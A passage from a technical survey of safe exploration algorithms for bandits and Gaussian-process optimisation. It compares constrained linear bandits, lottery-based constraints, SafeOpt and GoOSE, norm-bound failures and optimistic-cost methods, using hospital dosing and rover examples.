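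The worse bound covers the more interesting problems, those in which the cap forbids the action that the learner would otherwise choose. The model assumes a convex set of actions, and on such a set $\Delta$ can be positive only if the cap does not change the optimum. Suppose that the best safe action has a cost strictly below the cap and that some unsafe action has a lower loss. A small step from the safe action towards the unsafe one would then still be safe and would lower the loss, so the safe action could not have been the best. The optimum in these problems therefore lies on the boundary, where only the $T^{2/3}$ bound applies. This argument can fail for a finite list of arms, since there may be nothing between a safe arm and an unsafe one.

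Amani and colleagues propose a variant for a learner that does not know $\Delta$. The variant estimates a lower bound on $\Delta$ during the first phase and stops exploring once the phase is long enough for that estimate. It did better in their simulation, which used a finite list of arms and a positive gap, but they give no separate regret analysis for it. They also leave open whether the $T^{2/3}$ rate can be improved.

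### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Pacchiano and colleagues achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret even when the optimum lies on the boundary, but their model gives the learner more information. Each round returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost, which depend on separate unknown vectors. The learner also starts with a known-safe action whose mean reward $r_0$ and mean cost $c_0$ it knows, with $c_0$ below the cap $\tau$. Their rate carries over directly to Safe-LUCB's problem only in special cases.

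The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the cost of every action and discards actions whose bound exceeds $\tau$. This pessimism about cost keeps it safe. It then plays the remaining action with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, an optimistic choice that makes it explore.

Optimism normally works because the best action is always available, so the highest upper bound is at least as high as the true optimum. Here the best permitted action may be unavailable because the learner has not yet certified it as safe. Pacchiano and colleagues compensate by inflating the reward bonus, and their calculation shows where the slack enters.

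Let $w$ be the half-width of the confidence interval for the best action's cost. The upper bound on that cost is then at most $\tau + 2w$. Now blend this action with the known-safe one, giving it the largest weight $\gamma$ that the learner can certify. Since the blend's cost bound must stay at $\tau$,

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + 2w} .$$

Rewards are at most 1, so the blend earns at most $(1-\gamma)(1-r_0)$ less than the best action. If the algorithm multiplies the usual reward bonus by $\alpha_r$, the blend's upper bound on reward exceeds its true reward by at least $\gamma(\alpha_r - 1)w$. This covers the shortfall if

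$$\alpha_r = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau - c_0} .$$

The uncertainty $w$ cancels out, so the same multiplier works in every round. Any action that the algorithm prefers to the blend must look at least as good as the true optimum, and the usual proof for optimistic algorithms goes through with a bonus $\alpha_r$ times as large. The resulting regret bound is of order

$$\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau - c_0}\right) d\sqrt{T} .$$

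The slack $\tau - c_0$ is in the denominator. With treatment A as the known-safe action and a cap of 0.10, the slack is 0.06 and the multiplier is 14.3. If the hospital lowered the cap to 0.07, the multiplier would be 27.7.

Because it relies on blends, this version needs a star-convex set of actions, which the hospital's treatments do not form. For unrelated arms, Pacchiano and colleagues therefore move the constraint from the arm to the lottery. In every round the learner chooses a probability $\pi_a$ for each arm $a$, and the lottery's mean cost must satisfy

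$$\sum_a \pi_a \bar c_a \le \tau ,$$

where $\bar c_a$ is the mean cost of arm $a$. Their algorithm maximises the lottery's upper bound on reward while keeping its upper bound on cost at or below $\tau$. This is a linear program, and it always has a solution that puts weight on at most two arms.

Before anyone has received treatment D, its rate of liver damage could be anything up to 1. A lottery that gives D with probability $q$ and A otherwise stays within the cap, even if D damages the liver of every patient who takes it, as long as $0.04(1-q) + q \le 0.10$. So $q$ can be as high as 0.0625, or one patient in 16. If 4 of the first 50 patients on D suffer liver damage, the simple Hoeffding formula gives an upper bound of 0.27 on D's rate, and $q$ can rise to about 0.26. With a slack of 0.03 instead of 0.06, both values of $q$ would be half as large.

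### How much the slack matters

For $K$ unrelated arms, the regret bound is the multiplier $\alpha_r$ times a quantity of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This worst-case bound is very loose for a trial of ordinary size. With the hospital's three treatments and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 20,000 recoveries over 1,000 patients, while always playing A would lose only about 108 against the best lottery. The bound falls below the loss from always playing A only after about 65 million patients.

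Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{KT},\; \frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\right\} .$$

If the slack is as small as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the second term grows in proportion to $T$, and no algorithm can guarantee learning anything useful in time. But for the hospital's figures, that term is only about 5 recoveries, including the constant. The upper and lower bounds are therefore far apart, and it is still unknown whether the squared slack in the lower bound is the best possible.

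More informative feedback does not remove the problem either. In *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) consider a learner with quantum access to the process that generates rewards and costs. Its regret can grow far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. But on some problems, if the run is long enough, it must still lose an amount of order $1/\text{slack}$ times the reward gap between the safe action and the best one, even if it is given the exact slack.

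The learner does not need to know $r_0$ and $c_0$ in advance, because it can first play the safe arm until it has estimated both well enough. The time this takes depends on the inverse square of the slack, so a hospital whose current treatment is barely within the cap would have to wait longest before trying anything else.

### The lottery and the patient

A lottery over arms can meet the cap on average even when the arm it draws exceeds the cap. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama argue that a clinical trial should be safe in every round. Their argument counts against this formulation, because a low average cost across the possible treatments does not protect a patient who draws B.

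The objection is strongest once learning is over. Even for a hospital that knew every number in the table, the best lottery would give D to five patients in six and B to the sixth, rather than D to everyone. Its mean rate of liver damage is exactly 0.10. Over 1,000 patients, it produces about 708 recoveries and 100 cases of liver damage, compared with 700 and 80 if everyone gets D. To gain those eight or so extra recoveries, the hospital gives about 167 patients a drug that it knows is over the cap.

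Still, the lottery lets the hospital try treatments other than A. With unrelated arms, the two-worlds argument rules out any guarantee for the arm itself, so a strict rule would leave the hospital with treatment A forever. The lottery also limits each patient's risk. When the cost is the probability of an injury, the lottery's mean cost is the patient's overall chance of injury before the draw. That chance is at most 10% for everybody, so nobody has to be an experimental subject at much higher risk for the benefit of later patients.

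The cost may also fall on the organisation that runs the lottery. In one of Pacchiano and colleagues' examples, a company sends app notifications and wants to limit how many customers opt out. For that purpose, it is natural to constrain an average over messages.

It helps to separate untried arms from arms known to be bad. Giving one patient in 16 an untried drug is hard to avoid in any trial, and Chen and colleagues' algorithms, which use optimistic estimates of both safety and reward, also play some unsafe arms. But a hospital can avoid continuing to give B to one patient in six once B is known to be bad. It could use the lottery for exploration and drop an arm once the lower confidence bound on its cost exceeds the cap. In this example, the rule would eventually lead to about eight fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients.

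*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* also applies its requirement to a lottery, but the requirement concerns reward rather than a separate cost. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues give each arm a fixed value drawn once from a known distribution, so a single pull reveals that arm's value. The safe arm is worth 0. In every round, the lottery's expected value must be at least 0, given what the learner knows at that point.

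Their example has four arms whose values come from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2, 1, −1 and −2. The learner may play the first arm alone, or play it with probability 1/3 and the third arm with probability 2/3, because the expected value of that mix is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. The mix looks worse for that round but can be better in the long run.

If the learner plays the first two arms outright and both turn out to be negative (a chance of about 0.4% with these distributions), it can no longer offset the risk of the other two and must play the safe arm forever. The learner should therefore not play an arm with a high expected value on its own when it could use that arm to offset the risk of trying a less promising one. Once it finds an arm with a positive value, it can use that arm to offset the risk of trying all the rest. For example, an arm worth 1.5 allows the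 learner to try the third arm with a probability of 0.6 in each round until the draw selects it.

Bahar and colleagues turn this into a simple rule that mixes any untried arm of positive mean with the untried arm whose negative mean is closest to 0, in proportions that make the expected value exactly 0. The rule is optimal as the number of rounds goes to infinity if the negative-mean arms can be ranked so that each is more likely than the next to exceed any given value.

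This model allows no expected loss relative to the safe arm, so exploration depends on the learner's prior beliefs about the other arms. The guarantee holds in every round, not just with high probability, but only because the model assumes that those beliefs are correct. A lottery is defensible before the draw because someone who knew everything the learner knows would expect to do at least as well from it as from the safe arm. If the draw selects the third arm, though, that person would have reason to ask for a different arm.

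### When the average is within the cap but the outcome is not

Like SEGE's floor, all of these constraints apply to a mean, so individual outcomes can still be bad. This matters little for a yes-or-no harm such as liver damage, because the mean is then the probability of harm, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. It matters more for a graded cost such as the level of a toxin in the blood, because the average level can be within the limit while some patients are far over it.

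Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, place the cap on the realised cost, meaning the cost that a particular patient actually incurs. In their model, the learner sees a vector $X_t$ of measurements for each patient and chooses a dose $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The cost is

$$C_t = g(\alpha_t)\left(\langle X_t, \mu^* \rangle + \xi_t\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is unknown, $\xi_t$ is noise, and $g$ is a known function that rises from 0 to 1 with the dose. A larger dose therefore raises the average toxicity and also makes it less predictable. The learner must ensure that $C_t \le \tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in each round. A dose meets this requirement if

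$$g(\alpha_t)\left(\langle X_t, \mu^* \rangle + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau ,$$

with $\kappa$ a bound on the size of the noise.

Suppose that $g(\alpha) = \alpha$, that a full dose has a mean toxicity of 0.50 with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.20, and that the cap is 0.40. A cap on the mean allows 80% of a full dose, which brings the mean toxicity to 0.40, so half of patients exceed the cap. With $\delta = 0.05$, the stricter rule allows about 40% of a full dose, and about 0.7% of patients exceed the cap. This is well under the permitted 5% because the formula has to work for noise of any shape within the bound.

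In experiments with ten values of the cap, the realised cost exceeded the cap in 0.02% of rounds under Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm and in 13% to 24% of rounds under an algorithm that constrains only the expected cost. The second algorithm was not designed to control individual outcomes, so the comparison mainly shows how often the realised cost can exceed the cap when only the expected cost is constrained.

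The regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ and does not depend on $\delta$, but it does not count the benefit lost by following the strict rule, because it compares the learner with the best policy subject to the same rule. In the example, that policy already gives up half the dose and half the expected benefit. The algorithm needs no known-safe action as an input because the model supplies one, a dose of zero, which has no cost. The slack of this dose is $\tau$, which appears in the denominator of the regret bound.

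### What safety adds to the search for the best arm

Sometimes the learner only has to identify the best arm, and the rewards it earns while searching do not matter. A telecommunications company might spend a trial period looking for the best way to distribute power among its base stations while maintaining a minimum quality of service. In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) measure how many rounds such a requirement adds.

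Their learner may pull an arm at partial strength, which scales both its reward and its effect on a separate safety signal. It starts with one low strength known to be safe for every arm. It first pulls every arm at this strength and uses the results to work out how strongly it can safely pull each one. To find the best arm, it then repeatedly chooses the pull that best distinguishes the arm that currently looks best from its closest competitor.

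The test problem has three dimensions and four arms. The first and fourth arms point in almost the same direction and have mean rewards of 2 and 1.99, so they are hard to tell apart. The second arm has a mean reward of 0, but pulling it is the quickest way to learn about the direction in which the first and fourth arms differ. The safety limit allows only half-strength pulls of this second arm. An unsafe arm can therefore be valuable for its information even when it cannot be the best arm.

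On average over ten runs, the ordinary algorithm needed 1,915 rounds and 93.5% of its pulls were unsafe. The safe version needed 4,254 rounds and made no unsafe pulls. A pull at half strength gives a quarter of the information, so one would expect a large increase. The factor of 2.2 is specific to this small problem, which Shang and colleagues adapted so that the most informative arm would be unsafe at full strength.

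Safety can also affect the final answer, because the learner's estimate of how strongly it may pull the best arm is deliberately cautious and stays too low even after it has found that arm. If the true limit is 80% of full strength and the learner has certified only 72%, it gives up a tenth of the reward that the best arm could safely earn. A longer first phase narrows this gap but takes more rounds. In their experiments, Shang and colleagues found that updating the limits during the search could shorten it, though their theoretical analysis does not cover this.

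## Extending a safe set through similarity between actions

When similar doses have similar effects, a learner can use results from a 10 mg dose to establish that a 12 mg dose is safe before anyone has taken it. After trying 12 mg, the learner can use those results to certify higher doses, then try those and repeat the process. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds on this idea with an algorithm called SafeOpt. Unlike the linear models, SafeOpt assumes only that the reward function is smooth.

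One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. The electrodes can be placed in many ways, similar placements tend to have similar effects, and bad placements are often painful.

### The model

The learner chooses a point $x_t$ from a finite set and observes $f(x_t)$ plus noise. It does not know the function $f$, but every point it chooses must satisfy $f(x_t) \ge h$, a stagewise floor on expected reward. It starts with a seed set of points known to be safe. It aims to find a good point, so the rewards earned during the search do not count.

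SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and so expresses how similar the learner expects them to be. After $t$ measurements, collected in a vector $y$, the estimate at $x$ and its variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

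Here $k_t(x)$ contains the covariances between $x$ and the measured points, $K_t$ contains the covariances among the measured points, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ for points a distance $d$ apart. With a length scale $\ell$ of 5 mg, a precise measurement at 10 mg reduces the standard deviation by about 20% at 15 mg but only 1% at 20 mg.

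At each point $x$, the learner builds a confidence interval with lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ and upper bound $u_t(x)$, each a fixed number of standard deviations from the estimate. It keeps the tightest bounds so far, so the intervals never widen.

### One step by hand

The function has a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that it can change per unit of distance. A point $x'$ joins the certified set $S_t$ if some point $x$ already in the set satisfies

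$$\ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h .$$

Suppose that the seed is 10 mg, the threshold is 0.50 and $L$ is 0.02 per milligram. After some patients have taken 10 mg, the estimated recovery rate is 0.64 and the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.68. The learner can then certify every dose with

$$0.60 - 0.02\,|x' - 10| \ge 0.50,$$

which is every dose from 5 mg to 15 mg. If it knew that the rate was exactly 0.64, it could certify 3 mg to 17 mg, so its remaining uncertainty removes 2 mg from each end.

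SafeOpt next identifies certified points that are worth measuring. A point is a possible expander if a true value equal to its upper bound would let the learner certify a new point. The 10 mg dose still qualifies, because a rate of 0.68 would certify doses from 1 mg to 19 mg. A point is a possible maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set, so any dose with an upper bound below 0.60 cannot be the best.

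SafeOpt measures the expander or maximiser with the widest interval. The only data yet come from 10 mg, so the intervals are widest at the ends, 5 mg and 15 mg. Suppose it tries 15 mg until the lower bound there reaches 0.58. That certifies another 4 mg, up to 19 mg.

### The gap that the learner cannot cross

Suppose the true recovery rate peaks at 0.66 for 13 mg, falls below 0.50 between 21 mg and 27 mg, and then climbs to 0.80 at 42 mg. SafeOpt will never find the 42 mg dose. To certify a dose on the far side of the gap, it would need a dose on the near side with a rate high enough to guarantee safety at that distance. No such dose exists, because the same guarantee would cover the closer doses in the gap, which are unsafe. With two or more dimensions, the learner may be able to go around an unsafe region, but only if safe actions connect the two sides.

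A connection is not always enough. If the learner can measure rates only to within 0.01 and the connecting doses have a rate of 0.505, it can't establish that they are safe. Sui and colleagues therefore define reachability for a given accuracy $\varepsilon$. Starting from a set $S$, one step adds every point $x$ for which some $x'$ in $S$ satisfies

$$f(x') - \varepsilon - L\, d(x', x) \ge h .$$

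Repeating this step until it adds nothing gives the reachable set, and the best value in that set is the benchmark $f^*_\varepsilon$.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every point SafeOpt measures is safe and, after enough rounds, the certified point with the highest lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*_\varepsilon$. The number of rounds this guarantee requires grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes at least four times as many rounds. In the hospital example, SafeOpt is guaranteed to find a rate close to 0.66 with that probability. The benchmark $f^*_\varepsilon$ excludes the other 0.14 available at 42 mg because no learner with the same information could reach it safely.

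### How much to expand

Measuring expanders can lead to better actions, even though a dose at the edge of the certified set often gives little reward. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always plays the certified point with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes skipped poor points near the boundary, so it never discovered what lay beyond them and got stuck at a local peak. Both methods very rarely went below the safety threshold, while an ordinary algorithm with no safety rule often did. The results were similar on recorded data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries.

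People seem to neglect expansion too. In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) asked 61 online participants to maximise an unknown function on a line. Participants began with one safe input, made up to ten choices per block from 21 inputs, and were paid partly by total score. A single result below the threshold ended the block, so even a safe input could end it on an unlucky draw. On average, half the inputs were below the threshold.

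Participants scored better and survived longer than they would have by choosing at random. Schulz and colleagues then computed SafeOpt's three sets for each decision and used a regression to test which sets predicted the choices. Being in the safe set multiplied the odds of choosing an input by about 4.8, and being a possible maximiser multiplied them by about 5.6. The factor for possible expanders was only about 1.1, which was not significant.

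A second experiment gave 62 people a two-dimensional grid, with a threshold in five blocks and none in the other five. In the blocks with a threshold, the odds of choosing an option were about eight times as high if it was in the safe set, while being an expander again made almost no difference. Participants stayed close to the starting point, but their blocks lasted no longer than if they had chosen at random. In the blocks without a threshold, the odds were still almost four times as high for options in the safe set, perhaps because people had learned to treat low scores as bad.

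Schulz and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt describes people's behaviour well. The evidence supports this for its safe set and, on the line, for its maximisers, but not for its expanders. Not favouring expanders may be sensible in this task, because ten choices leave little time to benefit from a larger safe set, and every participant's score included the rewards earned along the way, which SafeOpt ignores.

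*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) argues that SafeOpt has the opposite fault, because it keeps learning about the whole boundary of the safe set even when the best point is already certified and lies well inside. A hospital using SafeOpt that only needed to choose between 12 mg and 14 mg would still give patients 5 mg to find out whether 4 mg was safe.

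Their remedy, GoOSE, is an add-on to an ordinary algorithm that has no safety rule. The ordinary algorithm proposes a point, and if that point is already certified, the learner measures it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures certified points that could help establish the proposal's safety, until it can either certify the proposal or rule it out at the required accuracy. If the ordinary algorithm proposed 25 mg, for example, GoOSE would test doses near the upper end of the certified range. In the worst case, it still explores everything SafeOpt would. On random functions in one and two dimensions, its average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's, though Turchetta and colleagues show this only as curves.

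### When actions move the learner

A hospital can choose any dose for the next patient, whatever it gave the last one, but a robot's action also changes where the robot is. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states, in which each action moves the learner to another state, possibly at random. An action can be harmless in itself but lead somewhere with no safe way out. Suppose a rover can slide down a sandy bank into a level hollow but can't climb back up. The hollow is safe judged by its own slope, but the rover is stuck if the only other exit crosses ground that turns out to be too steep.

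Moldovan and Abbeel dealt with this in 2012 by restricting the learner, as Turchetta and colleagues describe it, to policies that can get back to a known set of safe states with high probability. Sui and colleagues, whose own model has no states, point out that in this more general problem a policy that meets the requirement may not exist and the algorithms are more complex. They add that Moldovan and Abbeel don't guarantee complete exploration.

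In 2016 Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the return requirement with SafeOpt. Their learner knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. According to their later account, it certifies states by smoothness, as SafeOpt does, then keeps only those it can both reach and leave through other certified states. The rover would stay out of the hollow until it had certified an exit. GoOSE keeps this rule but, before taking another measurement, repeats the expansion until the certified set stops changing. On a chain of $m$ states where the data from each state are enough to certify the next, the 2016 method needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one.

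GoOSE's measured savings come from this setting. In 800 simulated grid worlds, it needed about 40% as many samples as the 2016 algorithm to find a first safe path to a goal. On real terrain maps from 16 locations on Mars, with slopes limited to 25 degrees, it needed 30% as many. A large saving is expected because the 2016 algorithm cannot take a goal into account. A third algorithm, which aims for a goal but does not guarantee finding a path, needed 38% as many samples as the 2016 algorithm and had a much lower travel cost than GoOSE.

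If the learner does not know where its actions lead, it needs further assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a safe starting policy and an approximate dynamics model with a known error bound.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's safety depends on its confidence intervals containing the true function. The width of these intervals depends on the function's norm, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies, relative to the chosen kernel. The learner must have an upper bound on this norm before it starts.

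The original formula for the width is too cautious to use. Sui and colleagues extend the interval by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds the square of the norm and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ samples can reveal about the function. Even with $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, this comes to more than 360 standard deviations by round 20 for $\delta = 0.01$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that, as far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb such as two or three standard deviations. That includes the GoOSE experiments, which used three. The guarantee then no longer applies.

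Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, running each version 10,000 times per function. They also tested a newer, tighter formula with $\delta = 0.01$, giving it a norm bound that was too low, correct or too high. In the table, performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum that the learner covered.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
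|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20, too high | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With the bound of 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was 13 times too high. Raising the bound for extra safety can prevent exploration. When the bound was twice the true norm, the learner got stuck at the start in two out of three runs.

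Safety also depends on the choice of kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the learner a length scale four times too long, which overstates how similar distant points are, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had a violation. Accurate predictions do not prevent this problem. In a test on a simple polynomial system, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports that very smooth kernels predicted well but their intervals covered the truth only about 34% of the time. A rougher kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals covered the truth 74.5% of the time.

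Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive a norm bound from what they know about a system. Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies points from a Lipschitz constant and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After observing $y$ at $x$, it certifies every $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h .$$

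LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to help choose where to measure next, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If both constants are right, the safety guarantee holds with certainty, but LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best reachable point.

LoSBO suits a machine with accurate sensors better than the hospital. One patient's outcome is 0 or 1 and the recovery rate could be anything in between, so $E$ would have to be 1 and the learner could never certify a new dose. The Lipschitz constant can also be wrong. If the true value in the dose example were 0.04 and the hospital assumed 0.02, it would certify 15 mg even though the recovery rate at that dose could be as low as 0.40. The experiments do not test this error, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the constant from the true function and added 10%. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller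 Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid bound is not trivial in practice.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of the largest norms among them as its bound. By their formula, 64 random functions are enough for 99% confidence that the bound is valid with probability at least 90%. They used the algorithm to tune a real inverted pendulum. However, the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. A function with a sharp drop in a region that the learner has not measured could break that assumption, and this would not show in the measurements.

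## No action known to be safe at the start

The algorithms described so far all start from something known to be safe: a baseline arm, a dose of zero or a seed set. A hospital whose treatments are all new has no such starting point, so even its first patient may receive an unsafe treatment. The hospital can't avoid the risk of violations, but it can limit their number or size.

### A penalty that high reward cannot offset

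Take treatments A, B and D again, with a cap $\tau$ of 0.10 on the rate of liver damage, and suppose that the hospital no longer knows that A is safe. Ordinary regret would credit it for every patient on B, which cures more people than D, the best permitted treatment. Chen and colleagues instead charge each round

$$\max\left\{\mu^* - \mu(a_t),\; \bar c(a_t) - \tau\right\},$$

where $\bar c(a)$ is the mean cost of arm $a$. The charge is whichever is larger, the reward lost or the excess over the cap.

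| Treatment | Recovery rate | Rate of liver damage | Reward lost against D | Excess over the cap | Charge per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |

Giving B to all 1,000 patients now results in a total of 100, whereas its ordinary regret was −50. Alternating between a very safe arm and a harmful one doesn't help, because no round has a negative value to offset the positive ones.

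The formula gives a lost recovery the same weight as a case of liver damage. A hospital that considers liver damage worse could multiply the second term by a constant, which would raise the total but not change how fast it grows with the number of patients.

### Safe until the data rule it out

In each round, Chen and colleagues' learner computes a lower confidence bound on the cost of every arm and excludes the arms whose bound exceeds the cap. It then plays the remaining arm with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. The learner is thus optimistic about both cost and reward. A learner that was pessimistic about cost could not choose a first arm, because the cost of any untried arm might exceed the cap.

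Optimism about cost also keeps the best permitted arm available. The rule excludes that arm only if the lower bound on its cost is above its true cost, which rarely happens.

The bounds have to hold at every point in the run, so they become more cautious as the run gets longer. After $n$ pulls of an arm with observed average $\hat p$, the learner treats a rate $q$ as plausible in round $t$ if

$$n\, d(\hat p, q) \le \ln\left(t (\ln t)^3\right), \qquad d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

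The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one rate rule out another.

Suppose the first three patients receive A, B and D in turn. The patients on A and B recover and the patient on D does not. The patient on B also suffers liver damage. In the rounds that follow, A and D cause no liver damage.

| Patient | Lower bound on B's rate of damage | Treatments that may be safe | Treatment given | Outcome |
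|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.094 | A, B, D | B (tied with A) | recovers, with liver damage |
| 5 | 0.219 | A, D | A | does not recover |
| 9 | 0.102 | A, D | A or D | either |
| 10 | 0.090 | A, B, D | B | either |

One injury in one patient is not enough to exclude B. Two injuries in two patients are enough, but only until patient 10, because the right-hand side of the inequality grows with $t$ and the lower bound on B's injury rate therefore falls while nobody is taking it. B then becomes eligible again, with the highest upper bound on recovery because both of its patients recovered.

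The learner has reason to retry B even though B injured its first two patients. D, the best treatment, could have had the same bad luck, and a learner that never reconsidered would then have lost it for good. Each retry also adds data on B, and if those data confirm a damage rate near 0.20, the trial must run much longer before B can be tried again.

For an unsafe arm that earns more than the best permitted one, the main term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the expected number of pulls is $\ln T / d(\bar c, \tau)$. For B this is about 156 pulls over 1,000 patients and 311 over a million, so a run a thousand times as long only doubles the violations. The smaller terms matter at first, though. With the formula above and an observed rate of 0.20, keeping B excluded at patient 1,000 would take about 286 pulls rather than 156.

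The learner gives up sooner on an unsafe arm if it is also ineffective. If B cured only 40% of patients, the main term would fall from 156 to 36, because B's low recovery rate would be enough to rule it out. The learner therefore pulls unsafe arms most often when their rewards are high. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the main term for an arm like B, so no algorithm that reliably learns to avoid bad arms can do better in the long run. The proof assumes that recovery and damage are independent yes-or-no outcomes.

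In one simulation of 50,000 rounds, their algorithm played unsafe arms about 550 times. An algorithm that constrains lotteries and another that constrains totals each played them at least 8,000 times, but neither is designed to keep this count low, since both allow unsafe arms as long as safer ones compensate.

The restriction to single arms can also leave no safe option. Suppose one drug exceeds a cap on liver damage but is far below a cap on nausea, and another drug does the reverse. Neither is safe alone, but a lottery that gives each to half the patients may meet both caps on average. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) allows lotteries for this reason and contrasts its model with Chen and colleagues' on this point.

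### When the learner has to locate the boundary

A learner with a finite list of arms only needs to find out which ones are safe, but one choosing from a continuous range of doses has to find the boundary between safe and unsafe doses. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) extends the method to linear programs, where the learner maximises $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ subject to constraints $\langle a^i, x \rangle \le \alpha^i$. The limits $\alpha^i$ are given, but the vectors $\theta$ and $a^i$ are unknown, and in every round the learner observes a noisy reward and a noisy value for each constraint. The paper's algorithm, DOSLB, plays the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those that might be safe.

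In the earlier example of a machine with a dial, the best safe setting is 0.5, where the strain equals the cap. A pessimistic algorithm that has only narrowed the strain per unit to between 0.9 and 1.1 stops at 0.455. A doubly optimistic algorithm chooses 0.556, the highest setting that might be safe, and the strain exceeds the cap by 0.056. Once the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.05, the excess falls to 0.026.

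In this example the excess shrinks but never reaches zero, so every round is a violation. Uncertainty shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the excesses add up to order $\sqrt{T}$.

Chen and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is a problem on which either the total reward lost or the total excess is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. This holds even when the wrong corners of the feasible region are clearly unsafe or clearly worse, which would be an easy problem if the learner knew the constraints. DOSLB's lost reward grows only like $\log^2 T$, while its total excess grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the user ignores any excess below a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, the remaining excess also grows only like $\log^2 T$.

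Chen and colleagues give two reasons for accepting small violations. First, a patient's response is usually continuous, so a liver score slightly past the limit has practically the same effect as one slightly within it. Second, a cap on the mean already allows some bad individual outcomes, and a small shift in the mean adds few more. The first argument fails where harm sets in abruptly, and the learner would be playing just past the cap for the whole run.

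In return, DOSLB doesn't need a safe region to start from, and its guarantee does not get worse as the slack of a known-safe action shrinks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not directly comparable with those for pessimistic algorithms, whose guarantees allow no violations.

### Discarding unsafe arms for good

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) argues that finding the unsafe arms is easier than finding the best one. An algorithm looking for the best arm must keep returning to inferior arms indefinitely, but one that only has to detect unsafe arms can discard each of them after a finite expected number of pulls. The paper's first version sets a minimum rate of safe outcomes, and the later one sets a maximum rate of damage.

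If the cap is zero, the learner discards an arm the first time it does damage. It never discards a safe arm, because a safe arm never does damage. An unsafe arm does damage only once, but it takes ten pulls on average to discard an arm that does damage one time in ten, and a thousand to discard one that does damage one time in a thousand.

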